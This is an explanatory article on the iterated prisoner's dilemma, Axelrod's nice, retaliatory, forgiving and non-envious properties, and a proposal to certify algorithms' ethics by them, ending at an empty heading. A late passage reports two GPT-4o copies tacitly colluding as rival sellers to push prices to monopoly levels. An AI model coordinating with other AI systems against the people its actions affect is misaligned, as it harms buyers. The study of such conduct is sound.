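# Behavioural tests of ethical conduct in algorithms: reciprocity, retaliation, forgiveness and freedom from envy

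## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's four properties

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by withholding help, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both help than if neither does. Economists, biologists, psychologists and political scientists use it to model cooperation between parties who answer to no common authority. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in about 1950. Some thirty years later, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played it against one another over many rounds, and he described what the high-scoring programs had in common. In 2017 three researchers proposed judging whether an algorithm is ethical by four of these properties: it is never the first to withhold help, it retaliates, it forgives, and it does not try to outscore its partner.

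### One round and many rounds

The name comes from a story in which the police hold two accomplices and question them separately. Each can confess against the other in the hope of a lighter sentence, or keep silent. If both keep silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. If both confess, neither confession buys much. In the general form of the game each player picks one of two moves without knowing the other's choice. To cooperate is to help the other player at a cost to oneself; to defect is to withhold that help. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these points, where each cell gives the score of the player whose move stands at the left:

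| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better in either case, and since the other player can reason the same way, both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

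Any payoffs with the order T > R > P > S produce this result. The definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S. Here 3 exceeds 2.5, so two players cannot escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* includes one reading of the game that treats the two moves as selfish behaviour and socially desirable altruism, but it cautions that benefiting oneself is not always wrong.

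Repetition can give players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects now may earn fewer points later. That reason disappears if both players know which round is the last. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Since both can foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod therefore concentrated on games whose end the players cannot foresee. He gave each round a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, relative to the round before it. The weight covers both the chance that the players never meet again and their preference for having points sooner. A player who earns 3 points in every round then has a weighted total of 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*).

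Tit for Tat is the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With *w* = 0.9, steady cooperation with a partner who plays Tit for Tat earns 30 points. Steady defection earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 points in turn, for a total of about 26.3. Axelrod proved that if neither of these patterns beats steady cooperation with Tit for Tat, no other strategy does. With *w* = 0.3, steady defection earns more than steady cooperation, 5.4 points against 4.3. For the payoffs in the table, the threshold is *w* = 2/3. Below it, a player who cares only about points does better by defecting against Tit for Tat at least every other round.

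### Strategies and how to write them

A strategy is a rule that determines a player's next move, or the probability of that move, from the moves so far. Four simple strategies recur in the literature. Always Cooperate and Always Defect ignore the other player's moves. Tit for Tat responds only to the other player's last move. Grudger cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects.

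Five rounds of Tit for Tat against always defect go as follows, with C for cooperate, D for defect, and the points in brackets.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | C (0) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | 4 |
| Always defect | D (5) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | 9 |

Tit for Tat loses only the first round, so the gap stays at 5 points however long the game lasts. Always cooperate would have finished with 0 points to its opponent's 25 in its place, and two Tit for Tat players would have scored 15 each. Grudger would have played these five rounds exactly as Tit for Tat did. The two strategies differ only when a partner defects and then goes back to cooperating. Tit for Tat then defects once and resumes cooperation, while Grudger defects for the rest of the game.

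A memory-one strategy looks back only one round. It can be written as a list of four probabilities of cooperating, after CC, CD, DC and DD in the last round, with the player's own move first. Tit for Tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), because it cooperates if the other player cooperated in the last round (CC or DC) and defects otherwise. Always cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1) and always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0). Grudger can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0) as long as nobody makes a mistake, even though it seems to need a longer memory. After its first defection, its own last move is always D, and both entries that begin with D are zero. The list doesn't include the opening move, which has to be stated separately. Tit for Tat and Grudger both open with cooperation.

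Fractions describe strategies that act partly by chance. JOSS, an entry in Axelrod's first tournament, played Tit for Tat except that it defected 10 per cent of the time after the other player cooperated. In this notation it is (0.9, 0, 0.9, 0).

### The two tournaments

No strategy is best against every partner. Defecting every round is a best response to always defect, and cooperating every round is a best response to Grudger if *w* is above 1/2. How well a strategy does therefore depends on which strategies it meets. To find out how strategies would do, Axelrod asked people who knew the game to submit them.

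*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first tournament. Fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, most of whom had published on game theory. Each entry was a program that received the history of the game so far and returned a move. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program called RANDOM that cooperated half the time. Each game lasted exactly 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get more stable averages. He ranked the programs by average points per game, not by games won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that never did would get 200 each.

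Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won with an average score of 504. The eight highest-ranking programs, which averaged between 472 and 504, never defected first, at least until the last couple of rounds. None of the other programs had this property, and the best of them averaged 401.

Axelrod sent entrants to the second tournament a detailed analysis of the first. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) counts 62 entrants from six countries, most of them computer hobbyists whom he had reached through magazines for users of small computers. (Accounts that give 63 strategies, such as *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), include RANDOM.) Axelrod kept the payoffs and the round-robin format but changed how long the games lasted, because a known last round had encouraged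 defections near the end. He told entrants that each game would have a 0.00346 chance of stopping after any given round, and he drew five game lengths from that distribution, between 63 and 308 rounds. Tit for Tat won again, entered only by Rapoport although anyone could have submitted it.

Thirty-nine of the 62 entries were never the first to defect. They included all but one of the top fifteen entries and only one of the bottom fifteen. Across the whole field, the correlation between never defecting first and tournament score was 0.58, which is substantial but leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained.

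### The four properties

Axelrod summed up his findings in two slightly different lists. He said Tit for Tat succeeded because it was nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Later in the book he gave players four pieces of advice: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. The four properties in the 2017 proposal combine the lists, keeping niceness, retaliation and forgiveness from the first but replacing clarity with the second list's warning against envy.

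A strategy is nice, in Axelrod's sense, if it is never the first to defect. He recommended niceness because nice programs did so well with one another. Two of them cooperate to the end and collect the full reward, whereas an unprovoked defection tends to set off retaliation that loses more points than the defection gained. Only one of the top fifteen programs in the second tournament, HARRINGTON, was not nice. Axelrod simulated a long series of further tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. HARRINGTON gained ground for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak programs, then declined as those programs disappeared, and was extinct by the thousandth. Axelrod acknowledged that defecting at once scores better than being nice if the players are unlikely to meet again.

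Niceness alone invites exploitation. Axelrod called a strategy retaliatory if it defects immediately after an "uncalled for" defection by the other player, though he admitted that he had not defined "uncalled for" precisely. The second tournament gave a reason to retaliate promptly. TESTER, David Gladstein's entry, defected on the first move to test the other player's response. If the other player ever defected, TESTER cooperated to make amends and played Tit for Tat from then on. Otherwise it cooperated twice and then defected every other round. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, never retaliated against TESTER because TESTER never defected twice in a row. Tit for Two Tats would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came twenty-fourth in the second.

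Axelrod informally defined forgiveness as a strategy's propensity to cooperate in the moves after the other player has defected. His best illustration of the need for it is a game between Tit for Tat and JOSS. Both cooperated for five rounds. JOSS made one of its random defections in the sixth, Tit for Tat retaliated in the seventh, JOSS retaliated in the eighth, and they continued to take turns defecting. A second random defection in round 25 set off another series of retaliations in the moves where each had still been cooperating, and from then on both programs defected in every round. They finished with 236 and 241 points out of a possible 600 or so. Grudger, which entered the first tournament under the name FRIEDMAN, was the least forgiving of the eight nice programs and also the lowest-scoring. Axelrod thought the best level of forgiveness depends on the field. He favoured more of it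 where the danger is endless recrimination and less where other players are probing for weakness.

The advice against envy has a different origin, in games Axelrod had his students play in pairs. He told them to collect as many points as they could and not to mind whether the other player had more, but they compared scores anyway. One student would defect to get ahead, the partner would defect to avoid falling behind, and both ended up with fewer points than they might have had. In this game, a player who is behind can catch up only by defecting, and defection brings more defection. A non-envious player does not try to outscore the other. Tit for Tat is an extreme case because it cannot outscore its partner, since it never defects first and never defects more often than the partner has. It won two tournaments without outscoring its opponent in any match. Axelrod recommended that players instead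 compare their score with what another strategy could have earned against the same partner.

Axelrod offered his four recommendations as advice on how to score well. The chapter containing them is written from the standpoint of an individual who wants as many points as possible, and the tournaments measured only points. He treated the question of whether Tit for Tat is moral separately. He wrote that the Golden Rule seems to recommend unconditional cooperation, but that this rewards exploiters and leaves other people to deal with them. He thought reciprocity was a better basis for morality, though hardly its highest form.

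### Operational tests

An operational test is a procedure that gives a verdict from observable behaviour alone, by stated rules. The practical part of a driving test comes close, because the examiner watches the candidate drive and marks faults against a list, without asking about the candidate's attitudes. Niceness can be tested this way by checking the record of a game to see which player defected first, and any two examiners will reach the same verdict.

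Behavioural tests are useful for software because it is often impossible to read a program to find out how it decides. Anyone can read Tit for Tat, but a company may keep its code secret, and a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted by training, may have no line that a reader could recognise as the rule for when to cooperate. Anyone who can play a game with the program can still see its moves. The same test also applies to a four-line program, a neural network and a person, so their results can be compared. Axelrod's framework suits this use well because his players learn about each other only through their moves, and he did not assume that those moves come from deliberate choice, which allowed him to apply the theory to bacteria.

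Axelrod's definitions need more work than his framework before they can be used to test algorithms. An examiner would have to decide which defections are uncalled for and how soon cooperation must return to count as forgiveness. Freedom from envy is even harder to test, because it means not trying to outscore a partner, and a record of moves doesn't include a player's aims. The examiner would also need a partner that defects to tell Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grudger apart, because all three produce identical records as long as nobody defects.

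## A proposal to test algorithms for ethics by the four properties

Wang, Wan and Wang (2018), in *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI*, first circulated in 2017, wanted a test that writers of technical standards could use. The IEEE, a professional body of engineers that publishes such standards, was then drafting its P7000 series on ethics. Standards for the physical safety of robots already existed, but the ethics of machines' decisions was still unsettled. The researchers found the methods behind the new drafts unconvincing. They thought that rules collected case by case can contradict each other, pile up or leave gaps, and that engineers needed explicit mathematics they could compute with and check by experiment.

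The researchers began with a table of payoffs, in which an AI agent and a person each choose an action and the two actions together determine what each receives. One way to judge the agent is by these payoffs alone. The researchers called this utilitarian, although they mostly meant the rational pursuit of one's own payoff, not the total welfare that moral philosophers have in mind. The other way is to judge the action itself. They called this Kantian and represented it by a number, K, which they added to the agent's payoff whenever it took that action.

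They used a trust game to show that K can be estimated from data. Person 1 can end the game with $10 for each player or let Person 2 decide. Person 2 then chooses between $25 for herself with $15 for Person 1, and $40 for herself with nothing for Person 1. In the experiments they drew on, 46 of 98 first movers handed over the decision, and 31 of those 46 second movers chose to share. Sharing costs Person 2 $15, but only when Person 1 trusts her, which happened in slightly less than half of the games. If the observed choices are an equilibrium, neither option leaves her better off once K is included, so trustworthiness must be worth about $7 to her.

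The test for algorithms pairs an algorithm with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and uses Axelrod's four properties as its ethical standard. It does not use K. Wang and colleagues made the moral claim in brackets, writing that "greedy (unethical)" strategies tended to fail in Axelrod's tournament and "more altruistic (ethical)" ones won. They then judged two algorithms, first with a checklist of the properties and then by the scores each algorithm makes possible.

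### How an algorithm can force a line of payoffs

The extortionate algorithm plays (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0) and opens with a defection. It always defects after its partner defects. After its partner cooperates, it cooperates with probability 0.692 if it also cooperated in that round and 0.538 if it defected. The generous algorithm plays (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364) and opens with cooperation. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and sometimes after its partner defects. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had played both algorithms against students in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) used them again in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, and Zhijian Wang, that paper's first author, brought them into the 2017 proposal.

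Both are zero-determinant strategies, a class that Press and Dyson identified in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). A player who uses one can force a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. The name comes from Press and Dyson's proof, which uses a determinant (a number computed from a square table of numbers) that becomes zero when the player picks the right probabilities.

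Simple bookkeeping leads to the same result. The extortionate algorithm's exact probabilities of cooperating after each of the four outcomes of a round are 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0. For each outcome, the expected change in its cooperation from one round to the next is that probability, minus 1 if the algorithm has just cooperated. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because its switches to cooperation and its switches away from it can differ in number by at most one.

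| Outcome (algorithm's move first) | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for algorithm, partner | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Probability of cooperating next | 9/13 | 0 | 7/13 | 0 |
| Expected change in cooperation | −4/13 | −1 | 7/13 | 0 |
| (Algorithm's points − 1) − 3 × (partner's points − 1) | −4 | −13 | 7 | 0 |

Each number in the bottom row is 13 times the number above it. If the changes average zero over the game, so must the bottom row, which means that

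algorithm's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1).

This calculation does not depend on the partner's strategy. The strategy affects how often each outcome occurs, and so where on the line the two scores fall, but no partner can move them off the line, however much of the game it remembers. In a finite game the relation is approximate, and the error shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

The generous algorithm works in the same way, but with 3 points as the reference instead of 1. Its exact probabilities are 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11. The quantity (algorithm's points − 3) − 3 × (partner's points − 3) is 0, −9, 11 and 4 for the four outcomes, which is 11 times the expected change in cooperation. The partner's average falls below 3 by a third as much as the algorithm's does.

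To find the ends of the lines, suppose first that the extortionate algorithm's partner always cooperates, so that only CC and DC occur. If *x* is the share of rounds that end in CC, then *x* = (9/13)*x* + (7/13)(1 − *x*), so *x* = 7/11. The partner earns 3 points in each CC round and nothing in each DC round, an average of 1.91. The algorithm earns 3 points in each CC round and 5 in each DC round, an average of 3.73.

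If the generous algorithm's partner always defects, only CD and DD occur. The share of CD, *x*, satisfies *x* = (2/11)*x* + (4/11)(1 − *x*), so *x* = 4/13. The algorithm earns 1 point in 9/13 of the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.69. The partner averages 5 × 4/13 + 1 × 9/13, or 2.23. The same method gives the scores against a partner who cooperates at random half the time, like the program RANDOM in Axelrod's tournaments.

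| Partner | Extortionate algorithm: its score, partner's score | Generous algorithm: its score, partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73, 1.91 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 2.56, 1.52 | 2.06, 2.69 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 0.69, 2.23 |

A partner who cares only about points does best to cooperate in every round with either algorithm. Against the extortionate one, this raises the partner's average from 1 to 1.91, but the algorithm gains three points for each point the partner gains. Press and Dyson pointed out that a player can demand a higher multiple than three, but the partner's best possible score then falls towards 1, leaving the partner less reason to cooperate.

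### The checklist

Wang and colleagues compared each of the four probabilities with Axelrod's descriptions of the properties, a procedure they called linguistic analysis. In their marks, reproduced below, Y means that the entry satisfies the property, N means that it does not, and a dash means that the entry is not enough to tell.

| Property | Extortionate: CC 0.69 | CD 0.00 | DC 0.54 | DD 0.00 | Generous: CC 1.00 | CD 0.18 | DC 1.00 | DD 0.36 |
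|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | N | – | N | – | Y | – | Y | – |
| Retaliating | – | Y | – | Y | – | Y | – | Y |
| Forgiving | – | N | – | N | – | Y | – | Y |
| Non-envious | – | N | – | – | – | Y | – | – |

The mark for niceness after CC is sound, because an algorithm that defects in 31 per cent of the rounds after mutual cooperation will eventually defect first. The mark after DC is harder to defend, because the algorithm has already defected and its next move cannot show who defected first. Grudger, the strategy (1, 0, 0, 0), would get an N there although it never defects first. The table also leaves out the opening move. If the generous algorithm opened with a defection, it would keep all its marks although it would not be nice in Axelrod's sense.

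Retaliation and forgiveness both depend on the same two entries, those after CD and DD. An agent that acts partly by chance can do both at different times. The generous algorithm apparently counts as retaliating because 0.18 and 0.36 are less than 1, and as forgiving because they are more than 0. The proposal sets no threshold for either property. On this reading, an algorithm that cooperated after only one defection in a hundred would be forgiving, and one that defected that rarely in response would be retaliating.

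Tit for Tat makes the difficulty plain. Its probabilities, (1, 0, 1, 0), include zeros after CD and DD, exactly as the extortionate algorithm's do, so an examiner who followed the published marks would have to call it unforgiving. The forgiveness that Axelrod saw in it shows in the DC entry, which the checklist uses for niceness instead. (Published formulas for forgiveness also disagree about which moves count.)

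Tit for Tat would also lose the mark for non-envy because of its zero after CD, even though it can never outscore its partner. It would therefore fail two of the four properties, and its marks would differ from the extortionate algorithm's only for niceness. It is not obvious why an examiner should look for envy after CD. Perhaps it is because the partner has just gained 5 points on the algorithm, and defecting now would stop the gap from growing. But an agent could also defect then just to discourage further defections. *Freedom from envy* has several meanings, and the entry after CD does not measure any of them well.

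An algorithm can also do better on the checklist without treating its partner any better. Press and Dyson's example strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) forces the same three-to-one line as the extortionate algorithm. It cooperates half the time after CD, so it would earn a Y for non-envy and in one of the two entries for forgiveness. A partner who always cooperated would still get 1.91 points to the strategy's 3.73.

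The choice of properties also affects the result. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) gives clarity as the fourth property. If the test did the same, an examiner would have to check whether a partner can work out the algorithm's rule, and Tit for Tat would fail on one property instead of two.

### The verdict from the payoff line

For their other test, Wang and colleagues plotted the algorithm's average score against its partner's. The scores that two players can reach in the long run fill a four-sided area with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). When one player uses a zero-determinant strategy, the possible scores all fall on a line. The researchers looked at the highest scores on each line. They concluded that the extortionate algorithm was unethical because its 3.73 against the partner's 1.91 was unfair. The generous algorithm and its partner both scored 3, which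 the researchers called "fair and efficient", so they judged that algorithm ethical.

This verdict describes only the top end of each line. At the bottom end, the extortionate algorithm and its partner get 1 point each, while the generous algorithm gets 0.69 to its partner's 2.23. The 2017 proposal gave only the top end, although the 2016 experiment by Wang and colleagues had given both ends of the generous line. Someone who always defects against the generous algorithm gets 2.23 points, more than the 1.91 points for someone who always cooperates with the extortionate one.

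One can still defend the verdict, because the generous algorithm bears the larger loss itself and its partner has a reason to improve, as steady cooperation would bring 3 points. Many people would say that an agent that accepts less than its partner wrongs nobody. But the algorithm is then approved because it bears the inequality itself, and no longer because the shares are equal. A standard would have to state which of these it requires, because a company whose software loses to every persistent defector may not agree that the arrangement is fair.

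Tit for Tat passes this test. Press and Dyson identified it as the member of the extortionate family whose multiple is 1, so both players get the same average payoff, which can be anywhere from 1 to 3. The proposal's two methods therefore give different results for the best-known strategy in the field. Their results also partly differ for the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), which scores on non-envy and forgiveness even though the researchers called its payoff line unethical.

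Wang, Wan and Wang considered the payoff line more practical and more accurate than a checklist. They wrote that checklists "could lead to arguable results", although the drafters of the P7000 standards used them widely. They are clearly right that checklists leave more room for argument. Two examiners who know an algorithm's four probabilities will draw the same payoff line, but they may well disagree about whether a probability of 0.18 counts as forgiveness.

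The line also doesn't set a threshold for unfairness. An extortionate strategy with a multiple of 1.01 would earn 3.01 from a steady cooperator and leave its partner 2.99, and an examiner would have to decide whether that is unfair. Many algorithms don't force the two players' scores onto a single line. Grudger and a partner who never defects both average 3 points, but if the partner defects once by mistake and cooperates ever after, their long-run averages are 5 and 0. Grudger's highest score is 5, and the highest score its partner can get in the long run is 3, so an examiner can't follow the instruction to look at the top of the line. If an algorithm's code is secret, the examiner would also have to test it against many different partners to find the line, since each partner supplies only one point.

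### The argument behind the proposal

The paper does not set out step by step why success in a game should say anything about ethics. To get from Axelrod's tournaments to a verdict on an algorithm, it needs something like these premises:

1. The four properties mark the strategies that win.
2. What wins by cooperating is ethical.
3. An examiner can read the properties from behaviour.
4. A verdict in this game carries over to the algorithm's other conduct.

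Later research only partly supports the claim that winning strategies have these properties. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind. Generous strategies did very well in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, where Stewart and Plotkin (2013) simulated populations whose members copy successful strategies. Except in very small populations, players spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict, even though such strategies tend to score less than a partner who defects. Results with human players depend on the conditions. Generosity earned more than extortion in the 2014 experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, but extortion averaged 2.94 points to generosity's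 2.26 in the 2016 experiment by Wang and colleagues when students played 500 rounds and knew that they faced a program. The proposal took its two algorithms from the 2016 experiment and calls the extortionate one, which won under those conditions, unethical.

That result casts doubt on the inference from winning to ethics. If success makes a strategy ethical, extortion was ethical wherever it won. Calling extortion wrong even when it wins requires a standard that doesn't come from the scores, and the tournaments no longer support such a standard. Others have made the same inference as the proposal. The writer William Poundstone remarked in a commentary in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, printed with replies by Press and Dyson (2012), that practically everyone who had written about Tit for Tat's success took it as "an affirmation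 of ethical values".

A better argument for the step starts from a comment in the same exchange by Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two founders of the evolutionary study of such games. In a population, a successful strategy spreads and increasingly meets copies of itself. Two extortionate algorithms defect from the start and never stop, so they earn 1 point each, while two generous algorithms earn 3 each. Sigmund and Nowak concluded that the only norm that does not defeat itself in this way requires players to guarantee each other as much as themselves. This is close to the familiar moral idea that one should act on rules everyone could follow. It gives a reason to prefer the generous algorithm even where the extortionate one scores higher against people. But the argument does not single out the four properties, because Always Cooperate, which never retaliates, also earns 3 points against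 a copy of itself. The argument also covers only the players' interests, although two companies may cooperate at their customers' expense.

An examiner who knows the four probabilities can identify the properties by applying the stated rules, once those rules are corrected. An examiner who has only a record of moves needs one in which the algorithm's partner defects, and even then cannot be sure that a probability is zero. If an algorithm cooperates after 1 per cent of defections, there is a 37 per cent chance that the examiner will see no cooperation in a hundred such cases, and so may mark the algorithm unforgiving.

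Extortion is hard to detect for a related reason. Hilbe and colleagues observed that it shows only in the pattern of cooperation and selfishness over the course of a game, not in any single selfish move. According to *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), an extortionate strategy's probabilities of cooperating must, by definition, satisfy an exact algebraic relation. Estimates of those probabilities from a finite record will almost never satisfy it exactly, so a practical test needs a tolerance.

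The claim that a verdict carries over to other conduct matters most for a technical standard, because companies sell software for purposes other than playing the prisoner's dilemma. Wang, Wan and Wang offered no evidence for it. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a more recent proposal to certify AI systems by their conduct in economic games, Chen, Hansen and Lu treat the claim as something to test. They argue that a behavioural profile is useful only if it predicts more than conduct in the games that produced it. They report training one version of GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, on a few hundred examples of choices by an imaginary player who gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Its resistance to prompts that try to get round a model's safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on part of a test for social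 bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97, but it made up facts as often as before.

These results suggest that training on games can change conduct elsewhere. The 2017 proposal depends on a different claim, that an algorithm which does well in the game without such training will also act well outside it. The findings of Chen and colleagues are less encouraging on this point. The original GPT-4o was highly cooperative in their games. When they had two copies set prices as rival sellers, with an instruction not to undermine profits, the copies drifted to the price a monopolist would charge, and at times above it, without communicating. The cooperation carried over to the market, but there it raised prices for buyers. Chen and colleagues would therefore tie any certificate to a particular version of a model, its instructions, its tools and its field of use, and would require a new test when any of these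 changed.

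## Whether the four properties lead to success

Axelrod found his four properties in the winners of two tournaments with very similar designs. *Properties of winning strategies* (2025), a note by one of the researchers who have since simulated tens of thousands of such contests, describes them as "somewhat of a generalisation from the particular". The 2017 proposal depends on the properties holding more widely, because a company's software will face different opponents from the strategies entered in 1980.

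*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reproduces Axelrod's result. Vincent Knight and his colleagues got the surviving Fortran code for the entries to run on modern computers, and Tit for Tat won again. They also found that the original field was especially favourable to Tit for Tat, which is hard to displace from first place as long as the original entries are the majority. Its victory therefore depended partly on which programs people happened to send in.

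### Tens of thousands of simulated tournaments

In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) tested 195 strategies from an open-source library against more varied sets of opponents. In each of 11,420 trials, their program drew between 3 and 195 of these strategies at random and ran four tournaments with them. In the standard tournament, every match had the same number of rounds, from 1 to 200. The second added noise, a chance that a player's intended move turns into its opposite. In the third, a match could end after any round with a fixed probability, and the fourth combined noise with an uncertain ending. Glynatsi and Knight counted 45,686 tournaments in all.

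They compared results by normalised rank, which runs from 0 for first place to 1 for last, however many strategies compete. Tit for Tat had its best results in standard tournaments, where its median rank was 0.34. This means that in half of those tournaments at least a third of its rivals finished ahead of it.

Defecting strategies did best in tournaments where a match could end after any round. Always Defect came second among the 195 strategies, with a median rank of 0.014, and the winners typically cooperated in fewer than 10 per cent of rounds. Something like this follows from Axelrod's own mathematics, which shows that a player can gain by defecting against Tit for Tat when the chance of another round is below 2/3. Glynatsi and Knight drew the chance of ending evenly from between 0 and 1, so about two thirds of these tournaments fell below that threshold. At the middle of the range, a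 match lasts only two rounds on average. When they looked only at tournaments where the chance of ending was below 0.1, defectors no longer dominated.

The published version of the study, by Glynatsi and colleagues, focuses on tournaments where the noise and the chance of a match ending are each at most 0.1. This is a fairer test of Axelrod's advice, because a tournament that reverses most of a strategy's moves hardly tests that strategy. Even so, Tit for Tat is not in the top fifteen in any of the four types of tournament. Grudger, which came last among the nice programs in Axelrod's first tournament, is in the top fifteen in both types with an uncertain ending. Two programs that use the known length of a match to defect in its last two rounds are in the top fifteen in standard tournaments and rank fourth and fifth in noisy ones.

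Ten of the top fifteen strategies in standard tournaments came from Harper, Knight and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). They had used a computer to vary strategies repeatedly and keep the versions that scored best against more than 170 opponents. Many of those opponents also played in the later tournaments, so the trained strategies had an advantage that Tit for Tat lacked.

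Glynatsi and colleagues concluded that a successful strategy should be nice if there is no noise or the games are long, quick to retaliate in short matches, and generous where there is noise. It should also be clever, adapt to its environment and be "a little bit envious". This contradicts the fourth property in the 2017 proposal, freedom from envy.

Some of the evidence for this list comes from correlations between how often a strategy cooperated and where it finished. In the table below, a negative number means that strategies that cooperated more tended to finish nearer the top.

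| How often the strategy cooperated | Standard | Noisy | Uncertain ending | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After CC | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.09 |
| After CD | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| After DC | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| After DD | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Overall | −0.32 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.60 |

The first row gives some support for niceness, because strategies that kept up mutual cooperation finished higher in three of the four types. The support for retaliation is stronger, because strategies that cooperated after the other player had defected (CD and DD) tended to finish lower in all four. These are correlations across one library of strategies, many of them variants of each other, so they do not show that changing a strategy's behaviour would change its rank by a corresponding amount.

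The evidence on forgiveness is unclear. Tit for Tat forgives by cooperating after DC, and strategies that cooperated more after DC tended to place lower. This could mean that forgiveness hurts a strategy's results, but a strategy can also reach DC by defecting on a partner who did nothing to provoke it. The researchers could not tell the two cases apart because they had not kept a record of the round before DC, and they say that they did not test forgiveness in Axelrod's sense. They instead treated a low rate of cooperation after DC as a sign of envy.

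The researchers define generosity as cooperation after CD. Across the whole field, more generous strategies tended to place lower, but the winners often cooperated about half the time after CD, whereas Tit for Tat never does. The researchers took this as a sign that some generosity helps even without noise, except in short matches.

PSO Gambler Mem1, one of the trained strategies, placed tenth in standard tournaments, although it could exploit a cooperative partner. The study gives its behaviour in one of these tournaments as a sample. It opened with cooperation and always cooperated after mutual cooperation (CC), so it was nice in Axelrod's sense. It cooperated 51 per cent of the time after only its partner had defected (CD), and never after only it had defected (DC). If a partner defects once and then cooperates for good, there is a 49 per cent chance at these rates that the strategy retaliates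 in the next round. If it does, it defects for the rest of the match, collecting 5 points a round while the partner gets nothing.

According to Glynatsi and colleagues, Harper's team found that the strategies it trained cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. This may also explain why zero-determinant strategies, the class that includes the extortionate and generous algorithms, do not appear in the top ranks. An extortionate strategy tries to exploit every opponent and cannot establish mutual cooperation with a strong one.

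In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average player in its field. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain Tit for Tat's early success, since a strategy that copies its partners' moves cooperates about as often as they do. Matching the average makes sense as advice on how to win, but it is much less attractive as a standard of conduct, because the same agent would be cooperative in a decent population and uncooperative in a bad one.

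### A team that won by sacrificing its members

In 2004, a tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work attracted 233 entries, and participants could submit more than one. A team from the University of Southampton submitted 60. Rogers, Dash and colleagues explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament* that these entries opened each match with a pre-arranged sequence of moves to recognise one another, then coordinated to raise the score of one of them. Southampton entries took the top three places, although noise in the tournament could garble the opening signal.

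A forum discussion from that month, *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004), is a weaker source but gives more detail. In its account, one of two teammates would sacrifice itself so that the other could win repeatedly, and members defected against anyone outside the team. The sacrificed members finished at the bottom of the table.

With Axelrod's payoffs, a member that defects on a teammate who always cooperates gets 5 points a round and the teammate gets 0. If both cooperated, they would get 6 points between them. The team gave up points as a group to put a few members at the top, which worked because the tournament ranked each program separately.

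The University of Southampton (2004) announced the result as a win for agents that "collude, rather than compete with each other". Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote that the opening moves let the players recognise each other and act cooperatively. Both descriptions fit, but neither role in the team has the four properties, because the favoured members defected on cooperating partners and the sacrificed ones didn't retaliate. Many people thought the win was against the spirit of the game, in which the prisoners cannot communicate. Their complaint about the rules is reasonable, but in making it they also concede that a high score can come from something other than good play.

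### Generosity and extortion against people

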